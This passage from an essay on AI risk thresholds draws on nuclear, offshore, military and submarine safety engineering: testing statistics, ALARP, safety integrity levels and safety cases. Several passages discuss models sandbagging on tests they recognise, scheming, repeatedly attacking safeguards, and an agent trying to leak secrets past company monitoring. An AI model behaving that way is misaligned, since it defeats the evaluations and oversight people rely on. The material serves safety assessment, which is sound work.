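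The abstract of Starr's article gives the design target as 10<sup>−8</sup> a year, or "0.1 deaths/yr/million". These figures disagree, because 10<sup>−8</sup> a year is 0.01 deaths a year per million people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes the passage with the same mismatch. Starr probably meant 10<sup>−8</sup>, because *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) gives that figure, citing a different text that Starr wrote with Chris Whipple.

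Solomon and Nelson of the RAND Corporation compared about 90 proposed safety criteria for nuclear power. The proposed limits on core melts ranged from one in 2 million years of a reactor's operation to one in about 220 years. Reactors of the time would have met some of these limits and failed others. One proposal allowed a reactor to add 1% to the death rate of ten-year-old white girls, the lowest of any group in the population. That is about one extra death a year per million people. Another allowed as much extra radiation as the natural variation in radiation across the country, which Solomon and Nelson converted to a risk 20 times higher. They concluded that criteria with equally plausible justifications often differ by orders of magnitude. Better data would not settle these disagreements, because they are largely about values.

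### One death a year or ten thousand at once

A limit on each person's chance of death does not limit how many people may die in one accident. Suppose a million people live near a chemical works. With one design, an accident kills one of them every year. With another, the only possible fatal accident is an explosion that kills 10,000 people, and the chance of it is 1 in 10,000 each year. Both designs cause one death a year on average, and each resident's annual risk of death, which engineers call *individual risk*, is one in a million. *Societal risk* is the probability of an event that kills many people, and only the second design has much of it.

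Solomon and Nelson opposed giving large accidents extra weight. They argued that if indirect harm, such as evacuations and lost jobs, has already been counted, the extra weight counts it twice. Their argument is reasonable for a reactor accident in a country that can recover from it, but less convincing for a catastrophe that might leave nobody able to organise the recovery.

The choice between these measures matters more for AI because its harms could reach so many people. Starr was thinking mainly of people near a nuclear plant. Applied to the world's eight billion people, Starr's upper limit would permit 800,000 deaths a year, and even the design target would permit 80. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an AI system killed everyone would also just meet the upper limit. Anyone who borrows a nuclear limit for AI therefore has to restate it for a different population, and probably add a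 separate limit on catastrophes.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it has met the limit. British safety law deals with this by requiring companies to make risks *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

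This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the earlier example of the escaping computer worm, better containment cost $40m and removed $80m of expected harm. If the containment had cost $100m, it would have failed a cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company would probably still have to install it, because $100m is not grossly out of proportion to $80m. The company could refuse if the same containment cost $8bn.

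Britain's nuclear regulator combines ALARP with numerical limits. It considers a plant's risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). An operator whose plant falls between these limits has to show that further precautions would cost far too much for what they achieve.

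An AI developer often can't do this calculation, because it doesn't know how much a safeguard reduces the chance of harm. ALARP can still be useful, because British regulators usually begin by asking whether a company follows good practice in its industry. A developer would find it hard to argue that a safeguard was unaffordable if its competitors had already adopted it.

### Safety integrity levels

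Engineers use *safety integrity levels* (SILs) to turn an overall risk target into requirements for particular devices. SILs come from the international standard IEC 61508, which applies to most programmable safety equipment outside avionics and medicine. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) explains that the standard's approach was new in the 1990s. Engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, whereas under IEC 61508 they estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable.

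Suppose that without protection, pressure in a chemical tank would reach a dangerous level once every ten years, and the company is willing to tolerate a burst once in 20,000 years. An automatic shutdown system then has to work on all but one in 2,000 of the occasions when someone needs it. This puts it in SIL 3:

| Level | Chance of failure each time the device is needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, for devices in constant use |
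|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The shutdown system can have a SIL because it has one function and engineers know what counts as a failure. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a single level to be meaningful. A filter that blocks one kind of request could have a similar target if someone could measure how often it failed.

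### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers try a system *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate by asking which value of *p* would make that chance only 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that a shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the minimum for SIL 4, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total. For SIL 1, they need only about 30 failure-free trials.

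Testing alone is an impractical way to show that the most demanding targets have been met. Koessler and colleagues note that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. To demonstrate this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take about 340,000 years to complete those hours, and a fleet of 10,000 would take about 34 years.

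*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, examines whether programmers could get around this problem. Its target is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour. A system that just met this target would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Even engineers testing ten copies at once would expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure.

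One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, see how fast the program improves and extrapolate. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers fixed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once testers had fixed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would show up so rarely that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

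Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 hours, and their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments cannot confirm this independence at such low failure rates, and experiments with multiple versions gave them reason to doubt it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concluded that one can scientifically claim only "relatively modest" reliability. Aviation authorities therefore judge flight software largely by how carefully its developers wrote and checked it.

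Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target would take a little over a year. Language models have a similar advantage because a developer can run millions of test conversations at once.

Testing is difficult because somebody has to judge the answers. If a doctor needs five minutes to check a discharge summary, checking 30,000 of them takes 2,500 hours. A developer can use another model as the judge, but if that model misses half the mistakes, finding none in 30,000 summaries only shows that the error rate is below 1 in 5,000.

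Heavy use also makes very low failure rates matter. A service that handles a billion conversations a day and fails once per million will fail 1,000 times a day. A person who had ten conversations a day would see a failure about once in 270 years, so hardly any user would have reason to think the service unsafe. A thousand failures a day may be acceptable if they are invented quotations, but not if they are working instructions for making a nerve agent.

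### Users who search for failures

The 3/*n* rule works only if the tests are a random sample of what the system will face in service and its chance of failure stays the same. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing failure rate would require even more testing. When a developer replaces a chatbot's model, the earlier failure-free tests apply only to the old version.

Malicious users cause a worse problem. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A random sample of 30,000 prompts would have a 97% chance of containing none of them. But an attacker who finds one can reuse it and post it online, and the safeguards may then fail almost every time someone copies it. Attackers can also keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of getting through at least once.

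McDermid and colleagues mentioned attacks that succeeded tens of percent of the time, which would put the safeguards they targeted below even SIL 1. But any such percentage depends on who is attacking and how long they keep trying, so it isn't a fixed property of the safeguard. A more useful measure might be how many hours a skilled team needs to defeat the safeguard. Hiring experts to attack the model provides evidence about that time, but it can't provide an upper bound on the failure rate as random testing does.

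### Thresholds for capability and thresholds for risk

AI developers' safety frameworks have mostly relied on *capability thresholds*. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards before going further. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, tied safety measures to specific capabilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had chosen capabilities and did not appear to have clear limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept.

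A capability threshold triggers safeguards but doesn't specify how well they must work. One company might block 90% of attempts at misuse and another 99.9%, and both could report that they had responded to the threshold. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies also set *risk thresholds*, which limit the harm itself, and use them to set the capability thresholds.

For example, suppose that 200 criminal groups each try to shut down a hospital's network once a year, and 1% of them succeed. A regulator decides that an AI model may add no more than one successful attack every two years. This is the risk threshold, and it allows the success rate to rise from 1% to 1.25%. The developer then works out how good at hacking a model must be to cause that increase, and sets its capability threshold there. If a new model would raise the success rate to 1.5%, the developer needs safeguards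 that remove at least half of that increase.

One objection is that nobody knows these figures. If there are really 1,000 criminal groups, a success rate of 1.25% means 2.5 extra attacks a year, five times the limit. Quantitative risk models for AI multiply several such estimates together, so if four of them are each too low by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 81. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer low estimates.

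This is why Koessler and colleagues would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A developer can test whether a model finds a software flaw much more easily than it can predict the number of future criminals. They would give risk estimates more influence if the estimates became more reliable. In the meantime, setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable only after it has spent the money on a model. Even a rough risk model can show that an AI model requires more safeguards if the estimated harm exceeds the limit on the most optimistic assumptions.

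### Who should choose the number

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, are much less sympathetic to capability thresholds. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning replacing the established methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with vaguer ones. Engineers call a system safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that in AI, "safety" has come to mean that a model follows human intentions or lacks certain capabilities. They object that developers promise to prevent a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or stating how unlikely it has to be.

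They worry most about military use, where a model that helps choose targets may come with impressive evaluation results and familiar safety terms even though nobody has shown that it is reliable enough for that job. They also reject average human performance as the standard for such systems, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

Khlaaf and Myers West take from Starr the principle that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks, while the public, through its institutions, decides which risks to accept. AI companies that set their own thresholds are in effect deciding how many deaths are tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to make that decision together, as they say democratic institutions did for nuclear power.

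Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a company that profits from releasing a model should not have the final say on how much danger other people must accept. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate choice. But the nuclear precedent is less clear-cut than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, because many of the criteria that Solomon and Nelson collected came from engineers, industry bodies and expert committees. Starr was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, when the 1981 limits appeared. Experts with a stake in the outcome can usefully propose numbers, provided a public body chooses among them.

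It is harder to see how a public body would check whether a general-purpose model met its numerical risk target. Khlaaf and Myers West present SILs as an example of a proper threshold, but testing can't show that ordinary software in constant use meets the strictest levels, let alone a model under attack. They could reply that a system that cannot meet the threshold should not do the job. That is a good answer for a weapon or a reactor control, because the job is known and the buyer can choose something else. It helps a regulator less in deciding whether a company may release a model for thousands of uses, since a single threshold would have to cover all of them and a refusal would also deprive people of the model's benefits.

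Acting on capabilities without knowing the probability of harm is also closer to established safety engineering than the charge of revisionism implies. MIL-STD-882E sets how much checking software needs without estimating how often it will fail. But the standard also specifies what the checking involves and requires a government official to accept the remaining risk. Capability frameworks would fit this tradition better if they stated how well each safeguard must work and required someone outside the company to approve the remaining risk.

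## Safety cases: making the developer argue that the system is safe

Testing alone cannot show that a very dangerous system is safe enough, so somebody has to explain why the tests, the design and the precautions together justify using it. In industries that use *safety cases*, the company that wants to run the system writes this explanation, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s and spread in Britain largely because of an accident in the North Sea.

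### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the platform was badly managed. According to Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, the platform had no procedure for shift handovers, and workers often ignored the permit system meant to control dangerous jobs.

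British safety law traditionally consisted of detailed rules that legislators added after accidents revealed dangers. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that such rules could not keep up with technology. They also tended to cover equipment better than how people used it. Piper Alpha, for instance, had fire pumps, but the crew had switched them to manual control to protect divers in the water, and nobody could reach the controls after the explosion.

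Cullen reported in November 1990 and made 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted immediately (Barrell, 1992). Under the main change, the operator would keep primary responsibility for safety and prepare a safety case, which the regulator would continuously review (Hansard, 1990). Cullen reasoned that the people directly affected by a failure should organise safety. The government also moved enforcement from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

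From 30 November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case. The operator had to show that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent acceptance. Operators responded with changes such as installing new equipment and protecting escape routes better from fire.

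Britain still used detailed rules, however. It had already made emergency valves on pipelines compulsory in 1989, and in 1995 it added regulations on fires, explosions and emergency response. Some managers complained that these were a return to the old approach.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The UK Ministry of Defence requires safety cases through Defence Standard 00-056. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, describe an earlier edition as a contractual standard, meaning that it binds suppliers through their contracts with the ministry. The standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The American MIL-STD-882E lists the safety work a programme must do, while the British standard also requires an argument that the work was enough.

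The tank of compressed air is a simple example. The *claim* might be that the tank will not burst before its next inspection in five years. The *environment* is one factory, where a relief valve keeps the pressure at or below 1 megapascal. The *evidence* is an inspector's measurement that the wall is 4.5 millimetres thick, and records showing that it loses 0.1 millimetres a year to rust. The *argument* links the evidence to the claim by calculating that in five years the wall will be 4 millimetres thick and the stress will be 125 megapascals, half of what would deform the steel.

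A *defeater* is a reason why the argument might be wrong. Suppose the inspector measured the side of the tank, but water collects at the bottom, where the steel rusts at 0.5 millimetres a year. In five years the bottom would be down to 2 millimetres, and the stress would reach 250 megapascals. Philosophers call this an *undercutting* defeater, because the measurement was accurate but did not support the claim. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a report that an identical tank has burst in similar conditions.

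Writing down defeaters, the reasons a safety argument might be wrong, helps counter confirmation bias, since someone who sets out to argue that a tank is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. In a good case, the developer answers each defeater, for example by measuring the bottom of the tank, or admits that it remains open.

Work on a safety case starts when equipment is only a concept and continues while it is in service, according to the ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). If the ministry wants to use equipment before the evidence is complete, it can limit how people use it. Officials then have to consider how users will learn about the limits, who will enforce them and whether the limits might interact dangerously.

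### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the burning compartment, which had no fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a pipe carrying very hot air.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The Nimrod's safety case was the best chance to find these flaws. It took nearly four years to complete, ending in March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

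The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. It numbered the fire hazard around the hot pipe H73 but never assessed it properly. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. When BAE handed over the work in 2004, it deliberately did not tell the ministry how much remained unfinished.

The ministry's project team put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company that was supposed to provide independent advice, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. Those 30 years were weak evidence because the aircraft were ageing and the air force had started using them much more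 heavily.

The people who maintained the aircraft could have corrected some of the safety case's mistakes. The Military Aviation Authority notes that by 2006 operational Nimrods were leaking fuel about once a fortnight, and the safety case was far too optimistic about leaks. Experience had also shown that a valve could spill fuel during refuelling, and that the fuel could run back along the fuselage and in through the joints. But nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

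In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described similar problems in the military, including safety cases that consultants had padded to justify their invoices and audits that checked the process but not the quality of the argument. Cullen had heard many of the same complaints at his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one witness told him that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice. Because the same faults appeared in railways and military aircraft, the incompetence of a few people is not enough to explain them. A company that needs an accepted safety case has a reason to produce one even if it learns nothing from writing it.

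Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line staff a major role. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Academic advisers had told him that a case should argue that the risks are under control and show where more work is needed.

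His review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats this as evidence that safety cases are crucial. The accident is better evidence for following up on hazards, because H73 was already on BAE's list, and an ordinary hazard list would have been enough if someone had insisted on closing every entry.

### Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents

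The offshore oil industry provides some of the few figures on whether safety cases work. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) compared the estimated risks in 13 safety cases before and after the operators' planned improvements. Expected deaths on the 13 installations fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19.

These figures are predictions based on calculations by the operators and their contractors. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a comparison of before and after. An error does cancel out if it affects both figures in the same proportion, such as a mistake about how many people work on a platform. But the comparison will still be wrong if a new fire wall works less well than the operator expects, and both figures leave out any hazard that the operator never noticed.

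The regulations also do not explain all of the reduction. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of it, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies, and nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. In a separate survey, 72% of offshore workers said compulsory safety cases made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. That confidence does not show that the risks were managed well, because the Nimrod's safety case also made people more confident. Complying with the regime had cost the industry between £1.2bn and £1.4bn by the end of 1995.

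Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Det Norske Veritas that avoiding accidents in the North Sea saved more than twice what the safety case regime cost. The estimate compares the actual number of accidents with the number expected from past rates. It therefore counts everything that made platforms safer after Piper Alpha as a benefit of safety cases.

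Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (*Safety Cases*, 2021) reviewed the research and called the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they had little reason to understate its success. They found mostly practitioners' opinions and accounts of individual projects. Few companies publish their safety cases, and nobody has a comparable group of nuclear plants or aircraft without them. They point out that the evidence for most other safety work is also poor, so the useful question is whether the money would do more good elsewhere, such as on complying with detailed technical standards.

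Sujan et al. (2016) note that critics also blame bad safety cases for encouraging a "tick-box" approach. On present evidence, a legislature could reasonably require safety cases for AI because the reasons for them are plausible, but it would have no good basis for assuming that they would cut accidents by 70% or any other specific amount.

### The proposal for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first detailed proposals for using safety cases on the most capable general-purpose models. A developer would write one before a major decision, such as releasing a model. Reviewers inside or outside the company would look for flaws, and then executives or a regulator would decide.

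They sketch a case for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million a year. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, which they call an *inability argument*, following Clymer and colleagues. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, and the developer and outside specialists test for them. Because users will find ways to get more out of the model after release, the case includes a safety margin and expires once improvements have used up that margin.

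This sketch would not be sufficient, and Buhl and colleagues do not say that it would be. Tests can show that a model lacks certain skills, but the sketch gives no way to get from that finding to a probability as low as one in 10 million.

They prefer safety cases to detailed rules when nobody yet knows which precautions work and developers know far more than regulators. Both conditions probably hold for AI. However, a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and the decision depends on a regulator's judgement. Safety cases would also suit a legal system that relies on liability, because they could help establish afterwards whether a developer had been negligent. This would give developers a reason to argue carefully, but it might also tempt them to leave out awkward defeaters that a victim's lawyers could find.

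Cullen's reasoning applies less well to AI than to oil. An oil company that misjudges a fire hazard loses its own workers and platform. If a model helps criminals attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on patients with no connection to the developer. The developer therefore has less reason to look hard for defeaters, and someone else has to be responsible for finding them.

### A case that a model cannot help attack a hospital

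Suppose a developer wants to offer a small model through an online service. As in the earlier example, a regulator allows the model to raise the chance that criminals succeed when they try to shut down hospital networks by no more than a quarter, from 1% to 1.25%. The developer claims that the model will stay within this limit for the next six months, as long as people can use it only through this service and with the tools the service supplies.

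Testing the claim directly would be impractical, because the developer would need about 22,000 attempted attacks with the model and as many without it to reliably tell a 1% success rate from a 1.25% one. The developer instead focuses on taking over an administrator's account, a step that attackers usually have to complete and that inexperienced groups usually fail. It argues that a model that can't do this or help people do it will be of little use to those groups.

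| Step in the argument | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need an administrator's account | Investigators' reports on past attacks | The model may find a route that nobody has used before |
| The model can't take over an account by itself | It fails in all 300 attempts on easy practice networks | It may recognise the test and fail on purpose |
| The model doesn't help people take one over | Volunteers do about as well with it as without it | The trial may be too small, and criminals may try harder than volunteers |
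| These findings will hold for six months | The developer controls the service and its tools | Someone may steal the model, or discover a much better way to prompt it |

The 300 failures imply a success rate below 1% on networks that are easier than a real hospital's, but only if the model was trying. Models can sometimes tell from the wording or setting of a task that they are being tested, and a model that failed deliberately would produce the same record as one that lacked the skill. The possibility of deliberate failure is an undercutting defeater, like the rust at the bottom of the tank.

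The developer can respond by training a copy of the model to take over accounts. If the copy still fails after serious training, a lack of skill becomes a much better explanation than a lack of effort. The developer can also make the tests more realistic and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to train the skill. Recognising the test doesn't weaken this argument if it makes the model try harder.

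The evidence from volunteers has a simpler problem, which is that the groups may be too small. Suppose 13 of 100 people succeed with the model and 12 of 100 succeed without it. A developer might report that the model made no significant difference. But with groups this small, the results are also compatible with a model that raises the success rate from 12% to 22%, when the limit allows a rise only to 15%. Even if the model made no difference, the developer would need about 1,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise above the limit.

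The regulator should therefore reject this case for now. Laying out the argument was still useful, because it shows that the trial is the weakest part and roughly how much it would cost to fix. The developer would also have to justify assuming that the help is proportionally the same against a hospital as on a practice network.

### What developers and governments have published

An inability argument does not work for a model that hacks well. Buhl and colleagues suggest that its developer could instead argue that the safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

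In January 2025, researchers from the UK government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation, sketched an argument about safeguards, claiming that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company could not leak secret information past the company's monitoring. For evidence, a red team would build a version of the agent that tried to leak information and see whether the monitoring stopped it. This partly avoids the problem of models that hide their intentions, because the test assumes that the model is hostile. The defeater is that a capable model might find an attack that the red team did not.

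In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published tests for an inability argument about *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They tested whether models were stealthy enough, and aware enough of their own situation, to do serious harm by scheming. They concluded that the models of the time were not. This kind of argument weakens as models improve.

Anthropic went further by applying a structured argument to products people were already using. It published reports on the risk that Claude Opus 4 (October 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) would sabotage people's work. In both, it concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The reports are closer to Haddon-Cave's idea of a risk case than to a claim that the model is safe.

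These documents are mostly voluntary. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that AI companies commit to writing safety cases at set points in development and deployment, and choose their safeguards according to how much confidence each case justifies. Starting early matters. HSE found that some oil companies submitted safety cases for new platforms too late to have much influence on the design, and an AI developer that begins its safety case a week before launch will have the same problem.

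In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) looked at safety cases for AI in older industries. The few examples they cite concern hypothetical systems, and they expect that it will be difficult to reach the level of certainty nuclear plants require.

### The objection that these are not safety cases

Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" without the engineering behind it. A traditional safety case covers a particular use in a particular environment. It rests on systematic hazard analysis, such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) or a fault tree (a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it), and shows that the system meets a risk threshold set in advance. They find that the companies' frameworks lack all of these elements.

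Google DeepMind's framework, for example, described using a safety case to help set a target for how well safeguards should withstand attack. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target, and that choosing the target is a separate job. If a company does both in one document, it can choose a target to fit its evidence. They also criticise companies for replacing hazard analysis with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs.

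Defenders can answer that this criticism fits the companies' frameworks better than the research proposals. Buhl and colleagues include a numerical limit on risk. They also require a developer to show why following its own safety framework would keep the risk acceptable, not just that it followed the framework. The British sketch about leaked secrets specifies one deployment and one kind of harm. Buhl and colleagues also argue that a case can define who has access to a model and how, even if people use it for many things.

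A better-written safety case could fully resolve the complaint about the order of work. A public body could set the risk limit first, and the developer could then argue that its model stays within it. But writing down the limit does not provide evidence that the model stays within it, and for very rare catastrophes, careful drafting cannot provide that evidence.

Developers could also do much more hazard analysis. The hospital example already resembles a small fault tree, because it breaks an attack into steps to examine where the model could help. For agents they use internally, developers could apply methods such as STPA, as Carlucci and colleagues did from the outside. Red-teaming would still help find defeaters, but a list of successful attacks doesn't show which hazards the testers never considered.

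The lack of a defined use is harder to fix. A developer can make a clear claim about one kind of misuse, such as an attack on a hospital, without knowing every use of its model, because the attack is the same crime whatever the model was sold for. But that claim doesn't show whether the model will leave allergies out of discharge summaries. A hospital that uses the model to write them would need its own safety case, with the developer's evidence as one part of it. The Ministry of Defence already combines safety cases in this way when a ship or aircraft contains equipment that has its own.

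Civil aviation also divides the safety argument among the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline. The Military Aviation Authority explains that this works because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions. A hospital could create some of that stability by requiring the developer to keep the same version of the model available and to give notice of any change. The hospital would then review its safety case before switching to a new version.

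Khlaaf and Myers West accept that people can use the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence for other purposes, in what engineers call *assurance cases*. A developer could reasonably call its argument about hospital attacks an assurance case, or use Haddon-Cave's term, "risk case". Either name would make buyers less likely to mistake an argument about one danger for an assessment of the whole product.

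## Inspectors, licences and qualified users

A safety case protects people only if someone can find the weak step in its argument and stop the product. The Health and Safety Executive could do both in the North Sea. Armed forces can often manage without a separate regulator because, as the customer, they can refuse to pay.

### The buyer's power to refuse

A military buyer usually writes safety requirements into the contract, inspects the work and rejects equipment that doesn't conform. The US Defense Contract Management Agency keeps staff in contractors' plants for this purpose. They have to be there during manufacture because a weld is hard to inspect once a panel covers it.

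The Pentagon has used this power over software too. From July 2023 to July 2024 it refused to accept new F-35 fighters because the software for a major upgrade wasn't ready, and Lockheed Martin had to park the aircraft. But the Pentagon needed the fighters and nobody else made them, so it eventually accepted them with software that was still unfit for combat. It held back about $5m per aircraft until Lockheed finished the work.

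### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme shows what a determined buyer can achieve. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. A court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed. Sea water sprayed onto electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes. (Some analysts who later studied underwater sound recordings think an electrical failure came first.)

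The Navy had been warned about *Thresher*'s pipe joints. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14% below standard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in 2003 that this rate implied more than 400 substandard joints on the submarine. The yard had tested only as many as it could without delaying the ship.

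In December 1963 the Navy started SUBSAFE, a deliberately narrow programme that covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and the parts that bring it back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with the reactor, the weapons and fire.

Before a submarine may dive to its full depth, the Navy certifies its design, materials, construction and testing. For every part that SUBSAFE covers, the Navy requires *objective quality evidence*, a record of an observation, measurement or test that someone else can verify. For a pipe joint, this might include the approved drawing, the chemical analysis of the metal, the worker's qualification and the ultrasound result. An experienced engineer's opinion that the joint is sound does not count, and the Navy does not certify a joint with a missing record, even if the joint is perfect.

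Maintenance could undo all this, so the Navy also requires written authorisation to reopen a certified system. The authorisation lists what workers will disturb, and afterwards they have to produce new evidence for each part. Auditors check the records before certification and visit the shipyards regularly.

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes how SUBSAFE divides authority. The programme manager handles cost and schedule, a separate technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a safety office checks that everyone has complied. The manager can choose only among designs that the technical authority has approved. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, a sufficiently senior official can accept a High risk because reducing it would take too long.

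Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, with 99 men. The Navy had not certified *Scorpion* under SUBSAFE, and it has never lost a submarine it had certified. In 2005 USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port.

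Comparing SUBSAFE's record with the years before 1963 somewhat overstates the programme's effect. The Navy lost three submarines between the end of the Second World War and 1963. USS *Cochino* sank after a battery explosion and fire, USS *Stickleback* sank after a collision with another ship, and only *Thresher* clearly sank from the kind of failure that SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. Designs and training also improved. Still, more than 60 years without losing a certified submarine is a better record than anyone can show for safety cases.

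Even this system relies on honest records. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified the results of toughness tests on more than 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. The paperwork looked complete, and nobody discovered the fraud until a colleague noticed altered results. The Navy could have found it much earlier by retesting a small random sample of the castings itself.

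### Boeing checks its own aircraft

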